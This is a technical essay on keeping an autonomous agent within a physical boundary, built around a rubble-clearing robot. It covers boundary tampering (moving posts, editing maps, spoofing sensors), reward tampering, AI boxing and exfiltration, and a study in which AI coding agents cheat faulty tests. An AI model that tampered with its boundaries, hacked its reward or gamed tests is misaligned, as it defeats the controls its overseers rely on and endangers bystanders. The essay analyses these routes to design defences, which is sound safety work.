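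However, a penalty deters crossing only if the inequality at the start of this section holds for the largest gain the agent can find, and the engineer calculates it from the gains they have thought of. Suppose the contractor trains the robot with a penalty of 6 because the shortcut is worth 5, then promises a bonus for finishing early that raises the shortcut's value to 20. If the robot's planner weighs reward against penalty as it works, it will now cross. A network that only reacts to what it sees won't redo the calculation, but it has learned to avoid the edge only in the kinds of situation that came up in training. A more capable planner worsens both sides of the inequality because it finds more valuable shortcuts and the places where q is lowest. It may even lower q by interfering with whatever records the crossing.

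Violation budgets don't solve this, because they adjust the penalty automatically only during training, and the policy is fixed afterward. For a public footpath, a penalty therefore seems useful for making the robot attempt the shortcut less often, with a wall or a filter to block the attempts that remain.

A penalty for crossings has no effect if the filter is on during training and works, because the robot never crosses. The robot can then learn to drive at the edge and let the filter stop it. The contractor should penalize the filter's interventions instead. Those happen often enough for the robot to learn from, and each one means a moment of braking rather than a crossing.

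## When the agent or its operators can change what counts as the boundary

Penalties and filters act on crossings that a device has recorded or predicted, so they work only as well as the device locates the edge. It might locate the yard's edge from four orange posts, a file of coordinates or a sentence in the planner's instructions. *Boundary redefinition* is a change to the map, marker, sensor, rule or category that determines what counts as a crossing. After such a change, the robot can drive onto the footpath and the enforcement layer will still record it as inside the yard.

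### The 2012 argument about defining a box

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discussed this problem in 2012 for spatial restrictions on an oracle AI. They required the designer to define the AI's box so that no action of the AI could alter the definition, even though "stay in your box" seems an easy rule to write because it involves only physical space and no human values. The AI should also shut down if it was outside the box or if the concepts behind the definition changed.

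They had trouble finding a definition that met the first condition. If a physical marker defines the box, the box moves when the marker does. Coordinates need a fixed origin and an instrument that measures from it, and an AI that can affect the instrument can affect its own measured coordinates. A rule that involves time has the same problem if the AI can affect the clock. The designer also has to decide what counts as the AI: the computer, the program, a copy of the program somewhere else, or a machine that follows its orders.

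The yard robot could move a marker in the course of its job, because it has an arm and is meant to pick up loose objects. An oracle has no arms, so it would need a roundabout plan to get a marker moved.

| What decides a crossing | How it can change in the yard |
|---|---|
| The marker | The robot carries a corner post away with the rubble |
| The stored map | Somebody, or the planner's own code, edits the coordinates of a corner |
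| The position estimate | The robot works beside a wall whose reflections shift its satellite fix inward |
| The wording of the rule | The planner takes "stay off the path" to apply only to its wheels |
| The operator's permission | The agent asks for a one-time exception and keeps using it |
| What counts as the robot | The robot swings a bar over the path, or sends a second machine across |

The last row is the hardest to fix with better engineering. A bar in the gripper is attached to the robot, so a careful contractor can include it in h(x). A second robot has its own position and perhaps its own boundary. If the planner can send it instructions, the second robot can continue the work across the footpath while the first stays within all its limits. (Impact measures face a similar objection about agents that act through other agents.) The contractor could set one boundary for every machine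 the planner can command, but would then need an up-to-date list of those machines.

The shutdown condition is easier to carry over. A robot that detects it is outside the yard should stop, even if a truck carried it there. A change of concepts might be an update to the vision model that leaves the robot unable to recognize an orange post in the rain. The robot may not notice that its concepts have changed, so it seems better to have the enforcement layer compare version numbers and block startup when they differ.

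### A post worth moving

Suppose the robot earns 10 units of reward for a day's work inside the yard. If it cuts across the footpath, it earns 15 minus a penalty P for the crossing. It can also move the marker posts to the far side of the path, which takes time worth 1 unit of reward. The shortcut then lies inside the marked area, the sensors record no crossing, and the robot earns 14.

| Penalty P | Stay inside | Cross | Move the posts, then take the shortcut |
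|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 14.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 10 | −985 | 14 |

If the robot could not move the posts, any penalty above 5 would make staying inside the best choice. When it can move them, staying inside is never the best choice, and moving the posts is best for any penalty P above 1. Raising P from 6 to 1,000 only lowers the payoff from crossing without moving the posts, which the robot would not have chosen anyway.

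This assumes that moving the posts always works. If it fails with probability f, and the robot then incurs the penalty, the robot earns 14 − fP on average. Staying inside is best when P is above both 4/f and 5. The penalty must therefore be above 40 if one attempt in ten fails, and above 400 if one in 100 does. A large penalty can still deter a robot that often fails to move the posts, but it loses its effect as the robot gets better at moving them.

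In general, let g be what the robot gains from the shortcut and c what it costs to change the definition. When tampering is reliable, staying inside is best only if

P > g and c > g

Here g is 5 and c is 1. The contractor can raise c by setting the posts in concrete, or lower g by making the shortcut less useful. A second penalty, for moving posts, would also raise c, but a sensor has to detect the movement, and the robot may be able to interfere with that sensor too.

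### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analysed the general problem. An agent can raise its reward by interfering with the program that computes it or with the human feedback that updates that program, which they call *reward function tampering*. It can also interfere with the information the program receives. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

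Moving a post is input tampering. Editing a map inside the reward program is function tampering, and so is sending a misleading report to get the contractor to redraw the map.

Everitt and colleagues study both with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a node for each action, each relevant fact about the world and each reward, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so raises its reward. This is possible only if an unbroken chain of arrows leads from an action, through that thing, to a reward. The yard has two such chains:

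action → robot's position → recorded crossing → reward

action → posts' position → recorded crossing → reward

The contractor set the penalty to influence where the robot drives, but it also gives the robot a reason to move the posts. Setting the posts in concrete removes the diagram's arrow from the robot's action to the posts, and with it any reason to try to move them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a diagram can be used to prove only that an instrumental goal is absent, not that one is present. For example, if the robot lost 6 units by moving the posts, the diagram would still contain the same causal chain, but the robot would gain nothing by moving them.

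A small grid world in which the agent should push diamonds into a goal area illustrates function tampering. The reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake, but it switches to diamonds if the agent visits the user's square. Two other squares flip the sign of the reward for rocks and for diamonds. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by making both rewards positive and collecting everything.

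The theory covers agents that maximize reward while they work. A policy that finished training in a simulator gets no reward in the yard, and will probably move posts only if doing so increased its reward in training. A language model that plans from instructions isn't maximizing reward in the yard either, but it might still move the posts. If it is told to stay behind the orange posts, it can move them first and still follow the literal instruction.

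### What the proposed remedies would do in the yard

One remedy is to have the agent score every imagined future with its current reward function, even if that function would have changed by then. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. Suppose the boundary is a map inside the reward program, and the time spent editing it lowers the score by 1. With a penalty of 6, staying inside scores 10 and crossing scores 15 − 6 = 9. Editing the map before crossing lowers the score to 15 − 1 − 6 = 8, because the agent still applies the penalty using the unedited map.

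This works only if the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world solely through the agent's choices. A contractor could easily break that condition by storing a single map for both the reward program and the enforcement layer. The layer stops the robot 1.3 m inside the edge. If the robot moves the edge outward by 1.3 m in the shared file, it can use that strip without crossing the original boundary, so it benefits from the edit even when it scores the edit with the old map. The contractor can prevent this by keeping two files and giving the robot no access to the layer's copy.

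The remedy has two versions, which respond differently when the contractor wants to redraw the map. In the first, the agent takes into account that it will later act on the new map, so it has a reason to prevent the change. In the grid world, this agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. In the second, the agent plans as though its present reward function will always guide it, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a change, and in the grid world it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. A contractor who redraws the map every week as the rubble clears would want the second version, although that agent also has no reason to protect the map from accidents.

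Another approach treats the boundary as a fact that the agent has to discover. The contractor has an edge in mind, and the posts, map and messages are only evidence of where it is. Moving a post then achieves nothing, because the intended edge stays where it was. However, the designer has to specify how the evidence depends on the contractor's intention, because the agent never observes that intention directly and so can't learn the relationship from experience. If the designer assumes that posts always stand where the contractor put them, the agent will draw the wrong conclusion from a post that it has knocked over. The agent also has a reason to collect more evidence, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by forcefully interrogating the user.

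A variant uses the boundary that the contractor would have set if the robot had followed a harmless fixed policy, such as staying parked. The robot's actions can't change that hypothetical boundary. But this variant may exclude sensible corrections. If the contractor pulls the edge back 2 m because the robot skidded on wet clay, the correction doesn't count, since a parked robot wouldn't have skidded.

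If the reward program locates the edge by looking for posts, scoring futures with the present reward function does not stop a robot from moving the posts. To prevent this kind of input tampering, the paper proposes computing the reward from the full history of actions and observations, or from the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that has carried a post across the path has a record of doing so, and its estimate of where the path runs has not changed. A reward based on that estimate would still count the crossing. But the reward program has to interpret the estimate correctly, which is feasible for a pair of coordinates but much harder for the internal state of a large neural network.

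These remedies would be valuable because they don't depend on the agent being too weak to tamper. The paper supports them with causal reasoning and toy examples, but leaves practical algorithms to later work. They also would not correct a boundary that the contractor drew in the wrong place.

### When people move the boundary

Most boundary changes probably don't come from an agent trying to evade its limits. *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV*, an entry in The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes one case using a record from OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator. On 24 May 2019, an employee was labelling pallets beside an automated guided vehicle, a driverless machine that carries loads around a plant. Someone had changed the vehicle's software so that a previously excluded area was now "free". The vehicle set down a pallet of tiles there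 and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The employee went to hospital with a dislocated and fractured hip.

The vehicle's map showed it inside the permitted area, so a log of boundary crossings would have been empty. A better position sensor would only have helped the vehicle put the pallet in the newly permitted place more accurately. The emergency stop's failure mattered so much because the stop did not depend on the map.

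The drone maker DJI changed a boundary on a much larger scale. It introduced geofencing in 2013, and *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, by the US pilots' association AOPA, describes the old system as electronically preventing drones from flying over airports and other sensitive places. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its US apps would turn restricted zones into "enhanced warning zones", drawn from the aviation regulator's data. The pilot now gets an alert and decides whether to continue. DJI had made the same change in Britain and several EU countries a year earlier. In November, it began extending the change to all remaining markets and planned to retire its service for unlocking zones in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

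DJI had sensible reasons for this. A pilot could get instant approval from the regulator to fly near an airport but still had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request, and this delay was a serious problem for emergency services. The old zones also didn't always match the official ones. DJI adds that regulators had never made geofencing mandatory and that there was no evidence the earlier change in Europe had increased risk. It also says the system was always meant for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with zones that pilots had to ask DJI to unlock.

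Replacing the manufacturer's block with a warning matters more if an AI agent flies the drone. The warning is then only another input to the planner, which can ignore it just as it can ignore an instruction in a prompt. An operator who had relied on the block as a separate safeguard lost it by clicking "Update" in an app. Anyone who relies on another company's geofence should retest it after every update.

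### Protecting the map and the posts

NASA's Safeguard geofencing system treats the stored boundary as safety-critical data. Dill and colleagues handled it under standards written for airliners' navigation and airport-map databases, which require evidence that the data are suitable for their purpose and that nothing has altered or corrupted them since they were created.

On the yard robot, a digital signature could provide much of this protection. The contractor's office signs each map with a secret key that it never stores on the robot, and the enforcement layer will not run unless the signature matches the map. An ordinary checksum, a number calculated from a file's contents, would catch accidental damage but not a deliberate edit, because whoever edits the map can calculate a new checksum. The layer should also reject old versions, because last month's map still has a valid signature and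 may include a loading bay that people now walk through.

A signature would not have prevented the 2019 injury if the person who freed the area had the authority to sign. Somebody also has to check what the change does. The software could list every area that a new map opens and keep the vehicle out of each one until a second person has inspected it on site. Changes that only shrink the permitted area can take effect immediately, unless the robot is in the part being closed.

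Posts need a different kind of check, in which a laser scanner measures the six distances between the four corner posts. If the robot moves one post 2 m onto the footpath, the short side of the yard grows from 25 m to 27 m and one diagonal from 47.2 m to 48.3 m. Both changes are well above the robot's 0.3 m position error. But if it moves all four posts 2 m in the same direction, the six distances stay the same, so the scanner also needs to measure distances to a few landmarks that the robot can't move, such as the corners of a building. A satellite receiver with an error of 3 m could miss the 2 m shift.

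Giving the boundary its own sensor also has a drawback. Everitt and colleagues observe that when an agent and its reward program use the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them for its own work. If the yard robot covers its only camera, it can't find the rubble, but if the boundary has a separate camera, the robot can cover that one and keep working. The enforcement layer should therefore stop the robot whenever the boundary camera is blocked or loses its signal.

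### Keeping the limit out of the robot's reach

Signing a map protects the file but not the computer that reads it. Alt and colleagues argue that a robot that can physically modify itself could remove its guardrails and hack its own rewards, and that this ability would make safety hardware on the robot much harder to secure. They suggest that, in the extreme case, robots could build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. A boundary tied to one robot's serial number would then not cover any robot it built.

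This is a forecast, and today's robots are still poor at the fine work it would take. But breaking a safety device takes much less skill than rewiring it, so the contractor should make sure that a broken device stops the robot. For example, the relay that powers the motors could stay closed only while it receives a steady coded signal from the enforcement computer. If the robot smashes the computer, tears out a cable or snaps off an antenna, the signal stops and the motors lose power. To keep moving, the robot would have to imitate the signal or bridge the relay with a wire.

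Moving the parts off the robot makes this harder still. The contractor could mount cameras on tall poles outside the yard and use radio to send the robot permission to drive. The robot still carries the relay, so a dexterous arm might reach it, but it can't change the map or the cameras from inside the yard. If the robot can use the office network, though, it may be able to tamper with them that way.

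These defences raise c, the effort needed to change the definition. Tampering can remain possible as long as it takes more effort than the shortcut is worth. As robots become more capable, they find easier ways to tamper, so c falls unless the contractor keeps improving the defences. Everitt and colleagues likewise do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

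### Approved changes and what other agents learn from them

Some boundary changes are legitimate because the work moves to a new area. The agent could propose them, a person could approve or refuse them, and a log that the robot cannot edit could record who approved what and why. Most of what the approver knows comes from the agent's reports, so it makes sense to ask for a photograph from a camera the agent doesn't control. Small changes also add up, and thirty extensions of 20 cm move the edge by 6 m even if none seems large enough to justify a site visit. The approver should therefore always compare a request with the original boundary as well as the current one.

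If other agents can read the log, it may also influence what they do. The best evidence for this comes from software agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. They could report the fault or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade. In the main experiments, each agent could read a shared record of its teammates' work that labeled submissions as accepted or rejected.

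Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A general statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted also increased cheating. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated after reading the statement, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't shown it. The instructions still banned cheating, but the agents behaved as though the statement had overridden the ban.

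Correcting the record helped only partly. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance label as permission, that the record gives them a working method, or both. Only the second explanation applies to rejected cheats, because the record still contains the method.

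Warnings worked better if they came before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed that it had been accepted. Starting afresh also seemed to help. When agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation with an empty record, 32% cheated if their first record had also been empty, and 70% if it had contained an accepted cheat. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated.

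The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The tasks were also unusual in that no honest solution could pass, whereas a yard robot can normally finish its work inside the boundary. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to robots or used to predict that a fleet would copy one machine's trip across a footpath. They do give the contractor a reason to keep a log of exceptions for people and not feed it to every planner on the site. If a planner needs to account for an exception, the contractor can send it the new map without an account of how another robot obtained it.

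### Removing the gain

Every defence so far makes tampering harder to do or easier to detect. A contractor could instead try to ensure that the agent has nothing to gain from tampering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed along these lines, called BoMAI, for boxed myopic artificial intelligence.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It is *myopic*, meaning it chooses actions to maximize reward only within the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of zero. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 60, BoMAI loses up to 40 units of reward.

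The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the rewards are final. Any power the agent gained outside would come too late to increase its reward, so the design needs neither a penalty for leaving nor a sensor to detect escape. Because no reward is negative, the agent also can't improve its score by ending the episode early, unlike a robot that loses a point per step and can stop the losses by driving onto the footpath to end the episode.

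Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't enough, because the agent acts on its own model of the world, which could be wrong. It might model its reward as whatever number the computer has stored, and try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes the number. They therefore make the agent favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that an accurate model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards needs more memory than one without that link. Under this assumption, they prove that an agent with a strong enough preference for small models will probably settle on a harmless one eventually. They offer only informal arguments about the period before that. The algorithm is also far too demanding to run, since it would have to simulate the entire world many times over.

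The design suits a computer in a room because everything that earns the reward can happen in the room. The yard robot earns its reward by moving rubble, and the footpath shortcut benefits the robot within the same episode. The yard has no door to keep the robot's effects inside until the rewards are final, so a brick can roll into the stream while the robot is still working. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm. A robot with an arm might tamper with it directly, whereas an agent that can only print text would have to persuade someone to do it.

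The nearest practical equivalent is a robot in a closed factory cell. Many cells have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens the door. The same switch could end the episode before the door unlocks, with the reward based only on work finished by then. This would remove the agent's reason to influence anything outside the cell, provided that it ignores later episodes. A planner that keeps notes from one day to the next and is instructed to improve its weekly output does not ignore them.

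In the open yard, the contractor can still reduce the gain from the shortcut in more ordinary ways. The shortcut is worth 5 units because the skip stands at the far end of the footpath. If the contractor moves the skip so that crossing the path saves only 0.5 units, the robot earns 10 by staying inside, 9.5 by moving the posts before it crosses, and 10.5 − P by crossing without moving them. Any penalty above 0.5 then makes staying inside the best choice, even though the posts are as easy to move as before. But staying inside has to beat every shortcut the robot might find, and moving the skip deals with only one.

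## Effects that cross the boundary when no machine does

Even if the boundary posts haven't moved, the map is accurate and every machine stays inside the yard, bricks can land on the neighbours' footpath and mud can run into the stream. An *outside effect* is a change that the agent causes beyond the boundary without any machine crossing it. For example, a steel bar counts as part of the robot only while the gripper holds it. Once the gripper opens, the bar falls freely, and an enforcement layer that tracks the robot's position no longer measures where the bar is.

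### What gets past the edge

| What passes | By accident | As a means to the agent's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and debris | Rubble slides onto the path | The robot tips bricks over the bank to save a trip to the skip |
| Fluids and smoke | Rain washes silt from a fresh heap into the stream | It digs a channel to drain a puddle on its route into the stream |
| Heat | A faulty battery scorches the hedge | It cools its motors against the neighbour's wall so that it can work longer |
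| Sound, light and radio | Its reversing alarm wakes people | It sounds its horn to clear the path |
| Information | Its camera records passers-by | Its planner orders a part over the internet |
| People's responses | A child reaches through the fence to touch it | It asks a passer-by to fetch a tool |

The contractor can tell whether an effect is an accident or a means by asking whether the robot's plan would work without it. The robot can still clear the yard if the rubble stays where it is. But its plan fails if the passer-by refuses to fetch the wrench, and a capable planner will then try another person or channel. Preventing an accident usually doesn't hinder the agent's plan, so the agent has no reason to work against the remedy.

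A robot can also learn to cause an effect that was at first an accident. Suppose the contractor rewards the robot for each load that leaves the heap, instead of each load that lands in the skip. A slide onto the path then earns reward, and training will reinforce whatever behaviour caused it. A camera on the path would record the same bricks whether the slide was accidental or learned, so the contractor has to look for a pattern, such as slides that happen mostly when the robot is behind schedule.

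The hardest case for a physical boundary is a robot that asks a person to fetch it a wrench from outside the yard. The robot stays in the yard and speaks no louder than a person would, and the person is free to cross the boundary. But the robot now has a wrench, and the person may have walked across a road to get it.

The effects of robotaxi charging lots on their neighbours have led to a legal dispute. In November 2024, Waymo began using two charging lots on Broadway in Santa Monica, California. Residents reported reversing beeps, humming, flashing lights, noise from workers and congestion in the alley (Hall, 2026, *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute*). Some began blocking the cars and putting out cones (The Independent, 2025, *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars*). On 27 July 2026, a judge barred Waymo from running the lots between 11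 p.m. and 6 a.m. until the city's nuisance case comes to trial. The judge found that attempts to reduce the noise, lights and traffic had not eliminated the nuisance (Casuso, 2026, *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations*). In September, an appeal court suspended the ban while the appeal continues.

A perfect geofence would not have made the beeping any quieter, and some of the noise came from people. In the open, sound drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the yard robot's alarm measures 90 decibels at 1 m, an alarm sounding in the middle of the yard is still 68 decibels at the footpath, and it takes about 180 m to fall to 45. No margin that fits in a 25 m yard can contain the sound, so the contractor has to limit the alarm's volume or the hours of work.

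### A dropped load

Consider a drone that flies level at 10 m/s and 50 m above the ground, with a parcel on a hook. When the hook opens, the parcel keeps the drone's forward speed as it falls. Without air resistance, the fall takes

t = √(2 × height / g) = √(2 × 50 / 9.81) ≈ 3.2 s

and the parcel lands 10 × 3.2 = 32 m further on.

With EASA's default errors, a drone at this speed needs a margin of about 26 m to react and stop. Suppose the hook opens as the drone enters that margin, 26 m from the boundary. The drone covers 10 m during the reaction time and 9 m while braking, so it stops 7 m inside the boundary. The parcel lands 6 m outside, and the drone's position log contains no crossing.

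NASA's Safeguard system would do better because it bases its terminate line on how far the drone would travel without power, which here is the same 32 m. A parcel released before that line should land inside the boundary if it falls as the drone would. But a parcel on a long cable can swing, and if it is moving 3 m/s faster than the drone when the hook opens, it lands nearly 10 m farther.

An enforcement layer can give the release its own boundary function and keep the hook locked unless

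h = d − speed × √(2 × height / g) − allowance ≥ 0

where d is the distance to the edge in the direction of flight, and the allowance covers wind, swing, bouncing and position error. With an allowance of 15 m, a drone flying 50 m up may release its parcel no closer than 47 m from the edge at 10 m/s, 31 m at 5 m/s and 15 m when it hovers.

The yard robot can also throw things. If its gripper loses a brick while moving at 3 m/s, 1.5 m above the ground, the brick lands 1.7 m away. At a driving speed of 1 m/s, the margin that keeps the robot itself inside the boundary is only 1.3 m, so the brick could land outside.

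### What drone rules cover

Engineers and regulators have dealt with part of this problem. Dill and colleagues set nine criteria for a geofence, including "collateral damage", under which a system that detects impending violations should also account for events in which high-energy parts released outside the limits could be a hazard.

The CAA's *Containment requirements* makes a similar demand of British operators, but only at the upper two of three robustness levels. At the lowest level, the ground risk buffer normally only has to meet the 1:1 rule. At the medium and high levels, its design must also account for the weather, the drone's behaviour when a containment device activates, and probable single failures, including rotors and propellers that fly off. The CAA counts a failure as probable if it is expected to happen at least once in the drone's working life.

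For a drone limited to a height of 50 m, the 1:1 rule gives a 50 m buffer. A parcel dropped from that height at a forward speed of 10 m/s, just as the drone reaches the buffer, would land 32 m into it. Above about 16 m/s, the parcel would land beyond the buffer, as would a falling drone.

An engineer can't use the whole drone's fall to estimate how far a piece of broken propeller will travel, so that distance needs a separate calculation. The tips of a 40 cm propeller turning 5,000 times a minute move at about 105 m/s. A fragment that flew off horizontally at that speed from 50 m up would travel more than 300 m if there were no air. Air slows a light fragment quickly, so the true distance is much shorter.

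The buffer rule covers probable failures, and a drone that opens its hook on command has not failed. Unless some other rule forbids it, a planner could have the drone drop a parcel across the boundary and still meet every containment requirement. Neither set of criteria mentions smoke from a burning battery, noise, what the camera records or how people react to the drone. Dill and colleagues list electromagnetic interference, but only as something that might degrade the geofence, not as a way the drone might affect its neighbours.

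### Why the rule can't be "no effect outside"

No robot could obey a rule against every effect outside its boundary, although such a rule would close these gaps. A working robot warms the air and makes the ground vibrate. Even when switched off, a 500 kg robot pulls on a person 10 m away with a gravitational force of about 23 billionths of a newton.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom ran into this difficulty in 2012 when they considered how to box an oracle AI. A designer would want to let a stray electron leave the box, but not a deliberate stream of them. Limiting the size of the current doesn't separate the two cases well, because a current of one millionth of an amp, or about 6 trillion electrons a second, is far too small to light a room but can carry a command that opens a gate. A sensor at the edge can count the electrons but can't detect whether the agent sent them on purpose.

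A threshold makes sense for rubble, silt and heat because the damage they do depends on quantity. A few grains of sand on the footpath don't matter, but a barrowful does. For a channel that can carry instructions, the pattern of what gets through matters far more than the quantity.

### Boundaries as Markov blankets

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022) that people who want to box an AI should define the boundary by the flow of information rather than by anyone's preferences. Different observers can check a flow by counting bits, but they can only infer preferences from behavior.

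His definition builds on the *Markov blanket*, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of probabilities. Suppose that people on the footpath can see nothing of the yard except a signal lamp at the gate, which the robot turns red before it moves a heavy slab. The robot's plans affect what people do, because people stop when the lamp is red. But for somebody who already knows the lamp's colour, learning the robot's plans as well doesn't improve a prediction of what people will do. The lamp is then a Markov blanket between the plans and the people. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the condition as

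p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

where z is the inside, s is the outside and b is the blanket. Once b is known, the inside and the outside are statistically independent.

In the companion post, *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), Critch adds time and direction. At each step t, he divides the world into four parts:

- V, the *viscera*, is the inside.
- A, the *active boundary*, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, like the lamp.
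- P, the *passive boundary*, is the part that the outside mainly controls, like a call button at the gate.
- E, the *environment*, is everything else.

In a perfect boundary, the inside affects the outside only through A, and the outside affects the inside only through P. That makes the blanket "directed". Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leakage with *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The outward leak, which he calls *exfiltration*, is at each step

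I(V_t ; P_t+1, E_t+1 | A_t, P_t, E_t)

Critch measures *exfiltration*, the leak of information from inside a boundary to outside, by how much knowing the present state of the inside improves a prediction of the outside's next state when the present state of everything else is already known. *Infiltration* is the same measure for leaks from outside to inside. Critch then combines the values over time, for example by taking their average or maximum.

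We can distinguish a stray electron from a stream that the agent controls by how much information each exfiltrates, without judging intentions. A stray electron leaves at random, so it reveals almost nothing about the inside, but the agent can reveal up to one bit per step by switching a stream on and off.

### Whether exfiltration can limit a robot

Suppose the lamp and the button are the only approved channels, and the robot is equally likely to be digging or not in each minute. If people on the path can always hear whether it is digging, the sound leaks 1 bit a minute. If they guess right 90% of the time, it leaks 0.53 bits. Suppose also that a heap collapses onto the path in one minute out of 1,000, or about once every two working days, and that somebody who knew the exact state of the heap could have predicted each collapse. The collapses leak an average of only 0.011 bits a minute.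 By this measure, a motor that people can always hear is nearly 90 times as bad as the collapsing heap.

The measure can also miss the heap altogether. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) interprets a blanket in a physical system as the set of places through which all influence between inside and outside must pass. If the contractor takes that set to be the whole surface around the yard, including the air above it and the soil below, the rubble passes through the blanket and exfiltration stays at zero. Identifying the blanket doesn't restrict what passes through it. A comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, an introduction to Critch's idea, similarly objects that knowing an attacker can get in only through the expected surface doesn't help much.

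Measuring exfiltration would also be difficult. The four parts cover, in Critch's words, "literally everything in the world", and a contractor's sensors can detect leaks only in what they record. The result also depends on how often each event occurs. A robot that has never thrown a brick has leaked no information by throwing, even if it could start tomorrow, so the measure has the same weakness as judging a fence by a month without crossings.

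Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that a fixed blanket can't follow an agent whose path depends on what it senses. Demski later withdrew the objection, after John Wentworth replied that a blanket could consist of quantities, such as the temperature of the agent's skin wherever the skin is, instead of fixed places. The contractor can ignore movement because the edge of a yard stays still, but someone who wanted a blanket around a drone would have to account for it.

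Beck and Ramstead's algorithm finds moving blankets in data by labelling each element as part of an object, its boundary or its surroundings. They demonstrated it on a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simple chaotic system and a simulated cell, which are all much more orderly than a building site. They point out that finding a blanket shows only that a system can be divided in that way. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* similarly criticises earlier work for confusing a statistical tool with the physical boundary between an agent and its environment.

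Counting bits can't usefully limit exfiltration from the whole robot, but it can limit what one narrow channel carries. Suppose the robot's radio can send only one of eight status codes, once a minute at a fixed time. Each code carries at most 3 bits, so the radio can send at most 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, in an eight-hour day. This limit holds whatever the planner does, as long as it has no other way to use the radio. The contractor should still ensure that only a program expecting status codes reads them, because 180 bytes is enough for a short message to a person.

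### Listing the channels

The contractor can keep Critch's distinction between approved channels and leaks, and handle the leaks with ordinary engineering. This means listing the channels, physically limiting as many as possible, monitoring those that instruments can measure, and recording the rest as uncontained.

The list should start from what the robot can do, because a list of possible accidents will omit any that nobody thought of. The contractor writes down everything the robot can move, store, emit or transmit, then walks round the yard to see where each could go. If the planner runs on a server with internet access, the list should also include the server's connections, because the planner could use them to order a wrench without involving the robot.

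The best physical limits don't depend on what the planner does. A robot that carries 10 litres of hydraulic oil can't spill more than 10 litres. If loose rubble settles at a slope of about 35°, a heap 2 m high reaches 2.9 m out from its peak, and a heap half as high reaches half as far. A robot with no loudspeaker can't ask anyone for anything aloud, even something the contractor didn't foresee it asking for.

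Monitoring is weaker because it usually detects an effect that has already happened. A meter that measures cloudiness in the stream detects silt only once it is in the water. The contractor also needs a second meter upstream, since the cloudiness may come from somebody else's site. A meter may be enough for an effect that the robot can stop in time, such as a noisy alarm.

| Channel | Physical limit | What to monitor | Still uncontained |
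|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble | A low wall; no high heaps near the path | The path, by camera | A brick that bounces over the wall |
| Oil and silt | A small oil tank; a settling pond | The stream above and below the yard | Seepage through the soil |
| Heat and smoke | A fire-resistant battery box | Battery temperature | Smoke once a fire has started |
| Sound and light | A quieter alarm; shielded lamps | Sound level at the fence | Disturbance to people who sleep by day |
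| Radio and data | Eight status codes; no internet access | Every message sent | What people do after reading the codes |
| Requests to people | No loudspeaker or screen | Recordings from the fence | Gestures, and people who help unasked |

Whoever approves the job should see the last column, and so should the neighbours, because nothing on the site holds those effects back.

A capable planner may still find a channel that isn't on the list, or combine two that look harmless separately. For instance, it could use a camera to learn when a neighbour goes out, then use a radio link to send that neighbour a request. This is a good reason to remove whole capabilities where the job allows it, instead of banning particular uses of them. A general penalty on side effects is also appealing partly because it would not need a list.

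### When the job requires an outside effect

Some work can't be done without affecting what lies outside the boundary. A delivery drone has to leave things on other people's land. The yard robot makes noise when it breaks concrete, a lorry has to take the full skip somewhere, and rain will drain differently once the rubble has gone. A contractor who ruled out all of these effects couldn't clear the collapsed building.

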